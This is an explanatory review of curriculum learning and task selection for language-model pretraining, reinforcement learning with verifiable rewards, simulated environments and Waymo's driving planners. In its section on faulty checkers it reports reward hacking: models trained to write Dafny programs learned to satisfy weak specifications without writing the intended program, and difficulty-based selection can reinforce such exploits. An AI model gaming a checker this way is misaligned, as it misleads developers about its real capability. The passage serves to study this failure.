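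Each test used 512 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about 2 points. Ten measures, two directions, three models and five tests make 300 comparisons, so some differences of several points would appear even if order had no effect. Wu and colleagues guarded against such chance differences by giving the shuffled baseline as many attempts as the curricula, but the mathematics experiments compared all 20 orders with a single shuffled score for each model and test.

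One of the ten measures was p(1−p), where p is the model's pass rate on a problem. It is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Training on problems with high values first beat the reverse order in 12 of 15 comparisons. Five of those wins came from Mistral, whose low-first scores are identical on all five tests to its scores under a different measure, so either the two orders were the same or the results contain an error. Without Mistral the count is 7 of 10, which is weak support. An order fixed in advance also makes this measure less useful, because p changes as the model improves. Reinforcement-learning systems can re-estimate p during training and use it to choose tasks.

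### Why order interacts with the learning rate

Developers typically raise the step size η, usually called the learning rate, quickly at the start of training and later reduce it to nearly zero. Large steps make fast progress, but the gradient of each batch is noisy, so small steps at the end let the parameters settle. The two common schedules are cosine decay, which lowers the rate gradually through most of the run, and warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant and reduces it only near the end.

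Each update changes the parameters by the learning rate, η, times the gradient, so η weights the examples used in that update. If η falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, an example at the end moves the parameters 300 times less than one with the same gradient when η was highest. Modern optimisers rescale the gradient first, but η still largely controls the size of the update. A developer who saves the best data until last may therefore give it almost no weight.

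Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested how learning rate decay affects a curriculum, using models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. They sorted web text from lowest to highest quality, as estimated by a classifier, so their results don't directly show whether ordering by difficulty helps. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower validation loss than shuffling. This advantage shrank as they decayed the learning rate over a longer period or to a lower final value, and it eventually became negligible.

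A constant learning rate leaves the final parameters noisy, so the researchers replaced decay with checkpoint averaging. They averaged the last six checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, to cancel some of the noise without shrinking the updates. The table shows average scores on eight standard tests. The two-phase experiment used ordinary web text first and a smaller high-quality set later, but its sorted runs ranked the text from both phases together.

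| Order and learning rate | One dataset | Two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, decay | 50.56 | 47.49 |
| Sorted, decay | 50.34 | 48.01 |
| Shuffled, constant rate with averaging | 49.94 | 47.71 |
| Sorted, constant rate with averaging | 50.95 | 48.69 |

Neither sorting nor averaging did much alone, but together they gained 0.39 points on one dataset and 1.20 in two-phase training. The best recipe combined both with a mild learning-rate decay, to about a third of the peak. It gained 1.64 points according to the paper's abstract and 1.68 according to its detailed results. Shuffled data did best with a final learning rate close to zero. Earlier tests of sorting used that setting, which helps explain why they found so little benefit.

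These gains are modest, and some test scores rose while others fell. In the two-phase experiment, sorting with averaging raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 33.8 to 36.3 but lowered the score on physical common sense from 71.9 to 70.6. The validation losses are also somewhat biased towards the sorted order, because the validation text was high-quality and so resembled the text the model had just been trained on.

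### Placing a small set of good data

Most developers train on general web text and then on a smaller curated set, rather than sorting every document. The second phase is called mid-training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on when in training to use the curated set. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share, 10% in the smallest case, was mathematical text.

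The developer can put all the mathematics in the last 10% of this continuation, or mix it half and half with web text over the last 20%. Mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the continuation, but training on mathematics alone in the last 10% gave the lower loss when the rate stayed constant.

To see why, suppose the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero. It averages 5% of the peak over the last 10% of training and 10% of the peak over the last 20%. Mathematical tokens mixed into the last 20% therefore get twice the total weight of the same number placed in the last 10%. Spread evenly over the whole continuation, they would get ten times as much. With a constant learning rate, the total weight is the same wherever the tokens go, and placing them late has an advantage because pure mathematical training can correct noise left by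 earlier updates.

The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics data was added and reducing it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons of when to begin the decay, the best decay covered the last 10% to 40% of the period that included curated data. However, the experiments measured loss on the curated text and didn't test whether the models solved more problems.

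Other recent work supports this. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data over the final 10% of training gave the best score, 38.10, with a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule, but with cosine decay it did slightly worse than leaving the data mix unchanged. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) presents a way to choose where in training to place high-quality data. The researchers ran a finished model over its own training batches in their original order and found the point where its loss was lowest. They then trained new models with the same high-quality data in different tenths of the run. Placing the data at that point, which can be well before the end, worked best.

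Developers of full-scale models already use these ideas, though their reports rarely isolate the effect of order. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), scores eventually levelled off during general training on 10 trillion tokens, then rose again during a second pass over the best 1 trillion. The improvement could come from the higher quality, the repetition or the timing. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) combines sorting with checkpoint averaging, but only in the last three training phases, because a long stretch of low-quality text could destabilise a model early in training.

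### When a shuffled set is enough

For a long run on clean data, shuffling is the sensible default. It does about as well as any fixed order in the image experiments, and it avoids the risk of a badly chosen difficulty score. Easy-first training is worth trying when the run will stop long before the model has fit the data. If the problem is wrong labels, a developer should first check whether removing the suspect examples works as well.

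In language-model pre-training, the stronger case is for placing scarce, high-quality text where the learning rate is still large. Developers can delay the learning-rate decay or, if they must keep a steep decay, mix that text in earlier. The benefit depends on accurate quality scores. If an unusual but important kind of document were wrongly scored as poor, it would be placed at the start, where later training has the most time to overwrite what the model learned from it.

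For fine-tuning, the evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether to train from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Trying several orders takes little compute, but the comparison is fair only if the developer also trains on several shuffles and tests the best order on problems that weren't used to choose it.

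## How do reinforcement-learning systems pick tasks of the right difficulty?

In reinforcement learning, the learner attempts the training tasks, so its results show how hard each task currently is for it. Many developers now train language models on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

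### When a group of attempts carries a signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares several attempts at the same task to show whether each one was better than the learner usually manages. The comparison is needed because a reward of 1 doesn't show this on its own.

1. The learner attempts the task G times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
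2. The checker gives attempt i a reward r_i.
3. The training procedure computes an advantage for each attempt:

   A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. It adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more probable and attempts with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The system then learns nothing from the task, even though it used as much computation on it as on any other.

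If the learner's pass rate on a task is p, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. The chance that the group carries a signal is therefore

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Pass rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Chance of a signal, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
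| 0.05 | 0.048 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 0.95 gives a signal as rarely as one with a pass rate of 0.05. With two attempts, the chance of a signal is 2p(1−p), twice the learnability. Larger groups flatten the middle of the curve, and when successes are rare, the chance is roughly G times p.

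The mix of successes and failures also affects how much a group counts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect pushes successes and failures apart with a weight of √(p(1−p)), where p here is the share of successes in the group. A group with four successes out of eight has a weight of 0.5, and a group with one has 0.33. Hard tasks therefore lose influence mainly because most of their groups contain only failures, and less because their mixed groups have a lower weight.

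### Discarding uniform groups

Uniform groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, become more common as the learner masters more tasks, which leaves fewer useful tasks in each batch. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by over-sampling. It discards uniform groups and has the learner attempt more tasks until the batch is full. If half the groups are uniform, filling a batch takes about twice as many attempts.

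The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, with over-sampling last. Over-sampling raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Because the other changes were already in place, this result doesn't show how much over-sampling would help on its own.

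The extra attempts take a lot of computation. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with DAPO and with plain GRPO. DAPO took 212 seconds per step and 905 GPU-hours in total, while GRPO took 122 seconds per step and 528 GPU-hours. The DAPO researchers had argued that over-sampling need not slow training, because each step waits for the longest responses anyway, and their own run reached the same score sooner. The two findings are compatible because over-sampling adds computation to each step, and saves computation overall only if the learner needs far fewer steps.

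### Keeping a band of pass rates

A developer can also discard groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept only tasks whose current pass rate fell within a band, such as 0.2 to 0.8. They trained on 16 mathematics problems per step with 16 attempts at each, so this band admits groups with 4 to 12 successes. Their system replaces rejected tasks until the batch is full.

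Filtering raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 4.2 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5 points for one with 7 billion. It overtook plain GRPO in less than half as many training steps. The smaller model's largest gain, 10 points on AIME, represents only about three problems, since each is worth about 3.3 points.

Measuring difficulty during training seems to matter. When the researchers instead filtered the problems once, using the 3-billion-parameter learner's pass rates from before reinforcement learning, the learner averaged 26.3%, the same as without filtering. Filtering once with a stronger model's pass rates raised the average to 28.4%.

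Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer middling tasks. Training often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the initial model. On a single task, the distance between the initial model and the ideal result of training (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions) is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

This distance is zero when p is 0 or 1. For large β it is close to p(1−p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5. The paper presents that approximation as a lower bound for every β, but the exact distance can be smaller. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, it is 0.120, while the approximation gives 0.125. The peak also moves as the penalty weakens, and at β = 0.1 it is near p = 0.1. The argument is good support for leaving out tasks at the two extremes, but it doesn't show that a pass rate of one half is best.

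A pass-rate band also removes tasks the learner could still learn from. If a task has a pass rate of 0.05, 16 attempts will include both successes and failures 56% of the time, but will include the four successes needed to reach a 0.2 minimum only 0.7% of the time. DAPO would therefore train on the task often, and the 0.2-to-0.8 band almost never would. The band also stops training on a task once the learner succeeds more than 80% of the time, even if failing one time in six would be unacceptable in use.

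### Predicting the pass rate before any attempt

With over-sampling and bands, the learner attempts some tasks that are then discarded. Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, instead uses a small BERT-based language model to predict the pass rate from the text of the question. This predictor trains for 100 steps on the pass rates from ordinary GRPO before it filters any tasks. After that, the learner attempts only tasks with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the predictor keeps training on the results. It rejected about 41% of the candidate tasks.

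The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Method | Average score | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with prediction instead of over-sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways, so the fairest comparison is between the second and last rows. Replacing over-sampling with prediction cut computation by 41% without reducing accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points across three training sets. The gain was smallest on the set where most tasks already suited the learner, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

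Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that prediction also creates a new risk of discarding informative tasks. If DEPO wrongly predicts that a task is impossible, the learner never attempts it, so only results on similar questions can change the prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that very aggressive filtering lowered accuracy.

Model predictive task sampling is a broader family of methods that works the same way in language-model training and simulated control. A predictor learns from the history of tasks and outcomes, scores a pool of candidates and picks a batch for the learner. For language models, it usually picks tasks with a predicted pass rate near 0.5. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that such predictors learn how hard the tasks were for the learner before its latest update. That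 update may change which of two tasks is harder. The resulting error can grow in proportion to the learning rate, and collecting more outcomes from the old learner doesn't remove it. The paper's own predictor takes the latest batch of outcomes as input and learns to forecast the next batch.

Researchers tested the new predictor on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On the harder of two versions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% after training on randomly chosen puzzles and 55.7% after training with the predictor. On the easier version, the scores were 73.8% and 75.1%. Training with three earlier predictors gave scores between 51.0% and 53.8% on the harder version, and one of them did slightly worse than random choice on both versions, so prediction doesn't guarantee a gain. The extra computation can be small. In a simulated walking task,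 training with the new predictor took 8% longer than training on random tasks.

### When the hardest tasks work best

These methods favour tasks of middling difficulty. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, instead recommend the hardest tasks for developers who can train on only a tenth of their tasks. Before training, they ran each model five times on each of GSM8K's school maths problems and ten times on each puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. They then trained the models with GRPO on the tenth of tasks with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, or a random tenth. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

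| Model and tasks | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, shuffled objects | 0.8 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, shuffled objects | 3.2 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Phi-4, shuffled objects | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

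The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 47% for hard tasks and 3 to 15% for easy ones. In the detailed results, however, the largest gain is 40.3 points, and only four of the seven rows fit the range for easy tasks. Random choice is also a more realistic alternative than deliberately choosing the easiest tasks. Choosing the hardest tenth gained 1 to 5 points more than random choice on GSM8K and 4 to 15 points more on the puzzles.

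The puzzle results rest on little data, because only 125 puzzles were available for training and the hardest tenth was about 12. In a summary of the work, Ye adds that only the training on hard tasks carried over to tougher competition problems. On that test of 15 problems, with eight tries at each, the model trained on hard tasks solved six and the untrained model solved five.

The hardest tenth came first in every row, which seems to conflict with the methods that prefer middling tasks, but much of the disagreement comes from how "hard" is defined. Pikus and colleagues rank tasks relative to the rest of the pool, and in a pool of school problems that a capable model mostly solves, the hardest tenth includes many tasks it can solve sometimes. Five tries are also too few to show that a task is impossible, since a model with a pass rate of 0.2 on a task will fail all five a third of the time.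 Their measurements confirm that these tasks were solvable. Impossible tasks would have produced no groups with mixed outcomes, but when Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, 34% of its groups had mixed outcomes, compared with 3.7% for the easiest tenth.

Timing accounts for more of it. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty once, before training, whereas Bae and colleagues measured it at every step. A task that starts at 10% passes through the middle range as the learner improves, while a task that starts at 80% is soon mastered. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a simplified mathematical model of GRPO that puts numbers on this. For one task in isolation, with a perfect checker, the quantity

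(1 − 2p) / √(p(1−p))

falls at a constant rate during training. It is 9.85 at a pass rate of 1%, 2.67 at 10%, zero at 50% and −2.67 at 90%. Climbing from 10% to 50% therefore takes as many steps as climbing from 50% to 90%, and climbing from 1% to 10% takes 2.7 times as many. At a pass rate of zero the quantity is infinite and the learner never improves.

A developer who selects tasks only once should therefore favour those with low but non-zero pass rates, while one who can remeasure pass rates at each step should favour tasks nearer the middle of the range. The advice to take the hardest tenth would probably fail for a small model on competition problems, because the model might not be able to solve any of that tenth.

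### Regret in simulated worlds

In a simulator, the selector can usually generate as many training levels as needed, such as mazes, racetracks or traffic scenes, but some will be impossible. A generator rewarded only for making the learner fail could wall off the exit of every maze.

Researchers therefore often aim for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the learner's result:

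regret = best achievable return − learner's return

Regret is the gap between the best achievable average return, meaning total reward per attempt, and the learner's. Suppose reaching a maze's exit earns 1 and failing earns 0. Regret is zero on an impossible maze, because nobody could do better than the learner, and on a maze the learner always solves. On a solvable maze with pass rate p, regret is 1 − p, so it is highest when the learner never succeeds, where learnability is zero. A selector using the true regret would therefore pick out the solvable tasks that the learner always fails, which pass-rate filters discard.

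Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return on a level, which usually means having already solved it. Three well-known methods estimate regret in different ways.

- **PAIRED** trains two players and a level generator. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used the second player's return in place of the best achievable return. The generator earns a reward when the second player does better than the learner, so it gains nothing from impossible levels.
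- **Prioritized level replay** needs no second player. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in the paper of that name, had the learner predict its future reward as it played, and replayed the levels on which its predictions were most wrong. They also returned to levels that had gone unplayed for a long time, because old scores become unreliable.
- **ACCEL** builds difficulty gradually. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, started from simple levels, made small random changes to those with high estimated regret, and kept the changed levels that also scored highly.

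These estimates are weakest on solvable levels that no agent has solved yet. If both players in PAIRED fail, the estimated regret is zero. A learner that always fails a level also learns to predict failure there, so its predictions are accurate and prioritized level replay gives the level a low score.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the usual estimates of regret instead tracked how often the learner succeeded, so learners spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. Choosing levels by p(1−p), where p is the learner's success rate on a level, worked better in several simulated worlds where each attempt either succeeds or fails. This approach is close to the methods now used for language models.

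Many simulators give graded rewards, so even failures can be informative. If two crashed landings earn different returns, the learner can tell which was better. This allowed Wen and colleagues to choose the tasks with the worst predicted results in simulated control. In a lunar-lander game with varying engine strength, the average return on the worst tenth of tasks, over ten training runs, was 186 with random sampling and 266 with their method. Choosing the worst tasks makes sense only if the learner can improve on them. If the pool included impossible landings, the selector would tend to choose those.

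### Tasks the learner never solves

Selection by pass rate treats all tasks with no successes alike. Suppose a coding assistant always fails both to restore a damaged database without losing records and to solve a puzzle whose answer key contains a misprint. Both tasks have a pass rate of zero, so DAPO, a pass-rate band or an accurate predictor would drop both. Dropping the puzzle helps, but the database task may matter more than anything else in the pool. Changing the thresholds cannot separate the two, because p(1−p) does not measure importance.

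GRPO would learn nothing from these tasks even if the selector kept them, so in one respect the loss is smaller than it seems. Rad and colleagues describe this failure to learn as a limit of the training method itself, which makes solutions the learner already produces more probable but cannot start from one it never produces. A developer who wants the learner to master such a task has to raise the pass rate above zero first.

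**More attempts** work when the pass rate is low but not zero. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts at a pass rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. A lone success may be a lucky guess based on faulty reasoning, and GRPO would still give it an advantage of about 17 in a group of 299.

Hints make success more likely by supplying part of the solution. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained a learner on a video game that rewards players only after long sequences of correct moves. They started the learner near the end of a recorded human game and moved the starting point earlier whenever it matched the human's score in at least a fifth of its attempts. Similarly, a developer can give a language model the first part of a worked solution and shorten that part as the pass rate rises. This method requires an existing solution, and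 the learner must eventually succeed without the hint.

**Easier variants** keep the skill but remove some of the difficulty, for example by asking the model to recover one damaged table instead of a whole database. People or models can write them, but a variant may leave out the part of the task that made it worth learning.

The easiest way to handle a failed task is to retry it later. Training on other tasks may have made it solvable by then. Bae and colleagues' system picks the least-visited tasks first and counts a visit even when it rejects the task, so rejected tasks eventually come up again. A developer who deletes failed tasks before training loses the chance to retry them.

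### Faulty checkers

All of these methods trust the checker. A set of tests may let a wrong program through, and an answer key may reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. If the checker accepts a share TPR of correct attempts and a share FPR of wrong ones, the pass rate that the selector measures is

measured pass rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

Checker errors can make useless tasks look ideal. Suppose the learner never solves a task, but the checker accepts 5% of its wrong answers. The measured pass rate is 0.05, so a group of eight attempts has mixed outcomes 34% of the time, and every answer the learner is rewarded for is wrong. If the learner has mastered a task but the checker rejects a fifth of its correct answers, the measured pass rate is 0.8. Then 83% of groups have mixed outcomes and appear to carry a training signal, even though the learner has nothing left to learn from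 the task.

Rad and colleagues worked out when such errors only slow training and when they reverse it. In their model, the outcome depends on the sign of TPR − FPR, the rate at which the checker accepts correct attempts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the difference is positive, the learner still improves, but more slowly. If it is zero, the learner makes no systematic progress, and if it is negative, accuracy declines. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy changed direction at the predicted point.

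This is reassuring about random errors, but a learner can also repeatedly exploit a weakness in the checker. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. The share of attempts that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this gain was suspect because the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without writing the intended program. After removing the vulnerable tasks and letting the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%.

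Difficulty selection can make this problem worse. As the learner gets better at exploiting a loophole, the task's measured pass rate rises from near zero through the middle of the range, just as it would if the learner were acquiring the intended skill. During that rise, the selector picks the task more often, which gives the learner more practice at exploiting the loophole.

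## Does training on mined hard cases make a self-driving system safer?

Self-driving companies have an unusually large pool for hard-case mining because their cars record everything they drive through, but most of these recordings are uneventful. Waymo researchers found that the company's car was the only road user moving in about half of a random sample of its recordings. In another quarter, other road users were moving but weren't necessarily close enough to matter. A planner, the part of the system that decides where the car goes, therefore trains mostly on situations that are easy to drive safely.

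In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to select difficult driving situations. Their study is an early large-scale test of hard-case mining on real fleet data, although all its results come from simulation.

### Waymo's difficulty model

Waymo regularly tests unfinished planners by replaying recorded drives in a simulator with the planner controlling the car. Engineers then look for collisions and near-misses the planner caused. Bronstein and colleagues used these existing results as labels for their selector, which works in three steps.

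1. It turns each recorded segment into two overhead images, one of the car's own path and one of the road and everybody else's paths.
2. A neural network converts the images into a list of numbers. The network learned to do this by judging whether two images came from the same segment.
3. A second, smaller network uses those numbers to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near-miss. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the difficulty score.

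The second network trained on 5,600 segments with a bad outcome and 80,000 without one. The researchers had discarded all but a tiny fraction of the safe segments, so bad outcomes were far more common in the training data than they are in practice. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of a collision, and only the ranking of the scores is useful.

The researchers then scored more than 5 million ten-second segments, or over 14,000 hours of driving, to train a new planner with a substantially different design. They didn't retrain the difficulty model for it. Reusing the model saves a lot of time, because scoring a segment takes much less computation than simulating it, but it works only if the new planner does badly in the same places as the earlier ones. This was largely the case. The new planner's collision rate rose with the difficulty score, as did its rates of leaving the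 route and leaving the road, which the difficulty model had never trained on.

### Results by sampling scheme

The new planner learned by imitating recorded driving. Bronstein and colleagues sorted the segments into ten equal buckets by difficulty and trained planners on different mixes. One fixed mix drew about 57% of its segments from the hardest bucket and 2% from the easiest. Another was a curriculum that began with equal shares from each bucket and ended with about 35% from the hardest and 1% from the easiest.

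The table shows the results on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments, averaged over ten training runs. A failure is a segment in which the planner hit something, left its route or left the road. Progress is the distance the planner drove along the route as a share of the distance driven in the recording.

| Training data | Collisions | Left route | Left road | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
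| All segments | 1.46% | 1.38% | 0.73% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest hundredth | 1.39% | 1.53% | 0.99% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Fixed hard-weighted mix | 1.17% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Even mix, then hard-weighted | 1.25% | 1.19% | 0.74% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
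| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 1.18% | 0.65% | 2.94% | 80.0% |

Training on all the data was no better than training on a random tenth of it. Both planners trained for 200,000 steps, so this shows that variety beyond half a million segments didn't help in a run of that length. A larger planner or a longer run might have benefited from the extra variety.

The curriculum had the lowest failure rate in the table. According to the paper's abstract, it led to 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence than training on all the data. The reduction in collisions is about twice its standard error, so it is reasonably convincing. The improvement in route adherence is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

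Training on hard cases alone was not enough. On the most difficult test segments, the planners trained on the hardest tenth and on the fixed mix had far fewer collisions than the curriculum planner. On easy segments, however, they did no better than the planner trained on a random tenth, and often worse, especially at staying on the route and the road. Their training data contained little easy driving. Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth recovered most of the lost performance, although that planner trained on twice as many segments as the others.

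The planner trained on the easiest tenth, by contrast, followed its route better than any other planner in the table but collided nearly three times as often as the planner trained on a random tenth. Bronstein and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on the route because its training segments, such as those on single-lane roads with no other traffic, contained little else.

### What importance weights did to the gain

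An appendix to the study tests whether to correct for uneven sampling with importance weights, which divide a case's natural frequency by its sampling frequency. These experiments didn't use the difficulty scores to set the mix. Every 1,000 steps, the system measured the planner's average loss L_i on each bucket i and set the bucket's sampling probability q_i by

q_i ∝ exp(γ · L_i)

where γ controls how strongly the mix favours high-loss buckets. With γ = 0.1 the mix stayed nearly even, and with γ = 1 the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75% of the segments. The system then multiplied each segment's loss by

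(1 / (10 · q_i))^β

Setting β = 1 gives the full importance weight for ten equal buckets, β = 0.5 gives the square root of that weight, and β = 0 gives no correction.

| Sampling | No correction | Partial correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, collisions | 1.32% | 1.39% | 1.63% |
| Strongly hard-weighted, collisions | 1.06% | 1.47% | 1.99% |
| Nearly even, any failure | 2.99% | 3.15% | 3.28% |
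| Strongly hard-weighted, any failure | 2.88% | 3.36% | 3.93% |

The planner trained on the strongly hard-weighted mix without correction had the lowest collision rate in the study. Full correction nearly doubled that rate, to well above the 1.50% for the planner trained on a random tenth of the data.

The paper doesn't explain this result, but there are two likely causes. One is that the correction works as intended. The hardest tenth again counts for only a tenth of the average loss, which removes the extra emphasis that had reduced the planner's collisions. This alone would bring the collision rate back to about 1.50%, and the result for nearly even sampling is consistent with that.

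The other is added variance, which could explain why strong upsampling ended up worse than random sampling. If 75% of a batch comes from the hardest bucket, those segments get a weight of about 0.13. The remaining quarter must represent 90% of the natural mix, so its segments get an average weight of 3.6. This batch estimates the average loss over the natural mix no more precisely than a random batch 31% of its size, and each update depends heavily on a few easier segments. The corrected planner's errors fit this explanation. It left its route less often than the planner trained on a random tenth but collided and left the road more often, as did the planner trained on the easiest tenth.

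Correction didn't hurt when Bronstein and colleagues combined it with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst of a range of possible mixes instead of on the natural mix alone. A parameter ρ sets how far the weights may move from exact importance weights. With nearly even sampling, full correction and ρ = 0.05, collisions fell to 1.16% and failures to 2.83%, the lowest failure rate in the study. In effect, the method cancels the selector's emphasis and adds a small, controlled emphasis of its own.

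The collision rate depended on ρ. It was 1.49% at ρ = 0.25 and 1.65% at ρ = 1. When sampling strongly favored hard cases, even ρ = 0.05 gave 1.58%. The researchers compared 15 combinations of these settings on the same test set, so the best one probably looks somewhat better than it is.

### Keeping the scores up to date

A fixed difficulty model can't show which problems the new planner has already solved. In *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead retrained the difficulty model in every round. Their system runs the current planner on a random sample of stored highway scenarios, records which ones end in an accident, and trains the difficulty model on the results. The model then estimates the accident risk of every scenario in the library, and the system samples training scenarios in proportion to that risk.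 This takes more simulation than Waymo's method, but the risk estimates apply to the current planner.

Faster simulators have since made it practical to rescore scenarios continually. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), Koprulu, Paz and colleagues trained planners by reinforcement learning in GPUDrive, a simulator that ran 800 traffic scenes at once in their main experiments. The scenes came from recordings that Waymo released for research. One planner controlled all the vehicles in a scene. It earned a reward for each vehicle that reached its goal and a penalty for each collision or departure from the road.

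The system, called CL4AD, uses prioritized level replay, which returns to scenarios with high scores and to those it hasn't used recently. Koprulu and colleagues tested seven scores. Three estimate regret (the gap between the planner's result and the best possible one), two measure learnability, p(1−p), and two measure how far the planner's driving departs from the recorded driving. The system ranks the scenarios by score and replays them with a probability proportional to

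rank^(−1/β)

where β, unrelated to the β in Waymo's weights, sets how evenly the system spreads its choices. Earlier work typically used values between 0.1 and 1. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 1, this term makes the top scenario 1,000 times as likely as the last one. Koprulu and colleagues found that larger values worked better and used 2 or 4. At β = 4, the top scenario is only 5.6 times as likely as the last. Their successful curricula were therefore quite gentle and continued to sample the whole pool, much like Waymo's best mixes.

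With 1,000 training scenarios, the planner needed a billion fewer steps and 77% less time than with uniform sampling to reach a 99% success rate on unseen scenarios. A billion steps took about 30 hours on the graphics processor used. With 10,000 scenarios, the best scores reduced the number of steps by over 55%, and with 80,000, learnability reduced it by 72%.

These figures measure how quickly the planner learned to pass a fairly easy test. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its goal, even if it hits another vehicle on the way, because the study counts collisions separately. The goals in the test scenarios are also only about one second of driving away, because the public test recordings leave out what happened later. In the 1,000-scenario experiments, collisions fell close to zero under several versions of the curriculum, but such short drives leave little time for a collision.

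### Different scores favour different traffic

As training went on, the regret scores selected for scenes with more vehicles than average, while the learnability scores selected for scenes with few. Learnability ranks sparse scenes higher because the system calculates p as the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. If one of two vehicles fails, p is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25. If one of 20 fails, p is 0.95 and learnability is 0.0475. Both scenes contain one failed vehicle, but the scene with two vehicles scores about five times as high. A developer who relied on this score could unintentionally neglect dense traffic.

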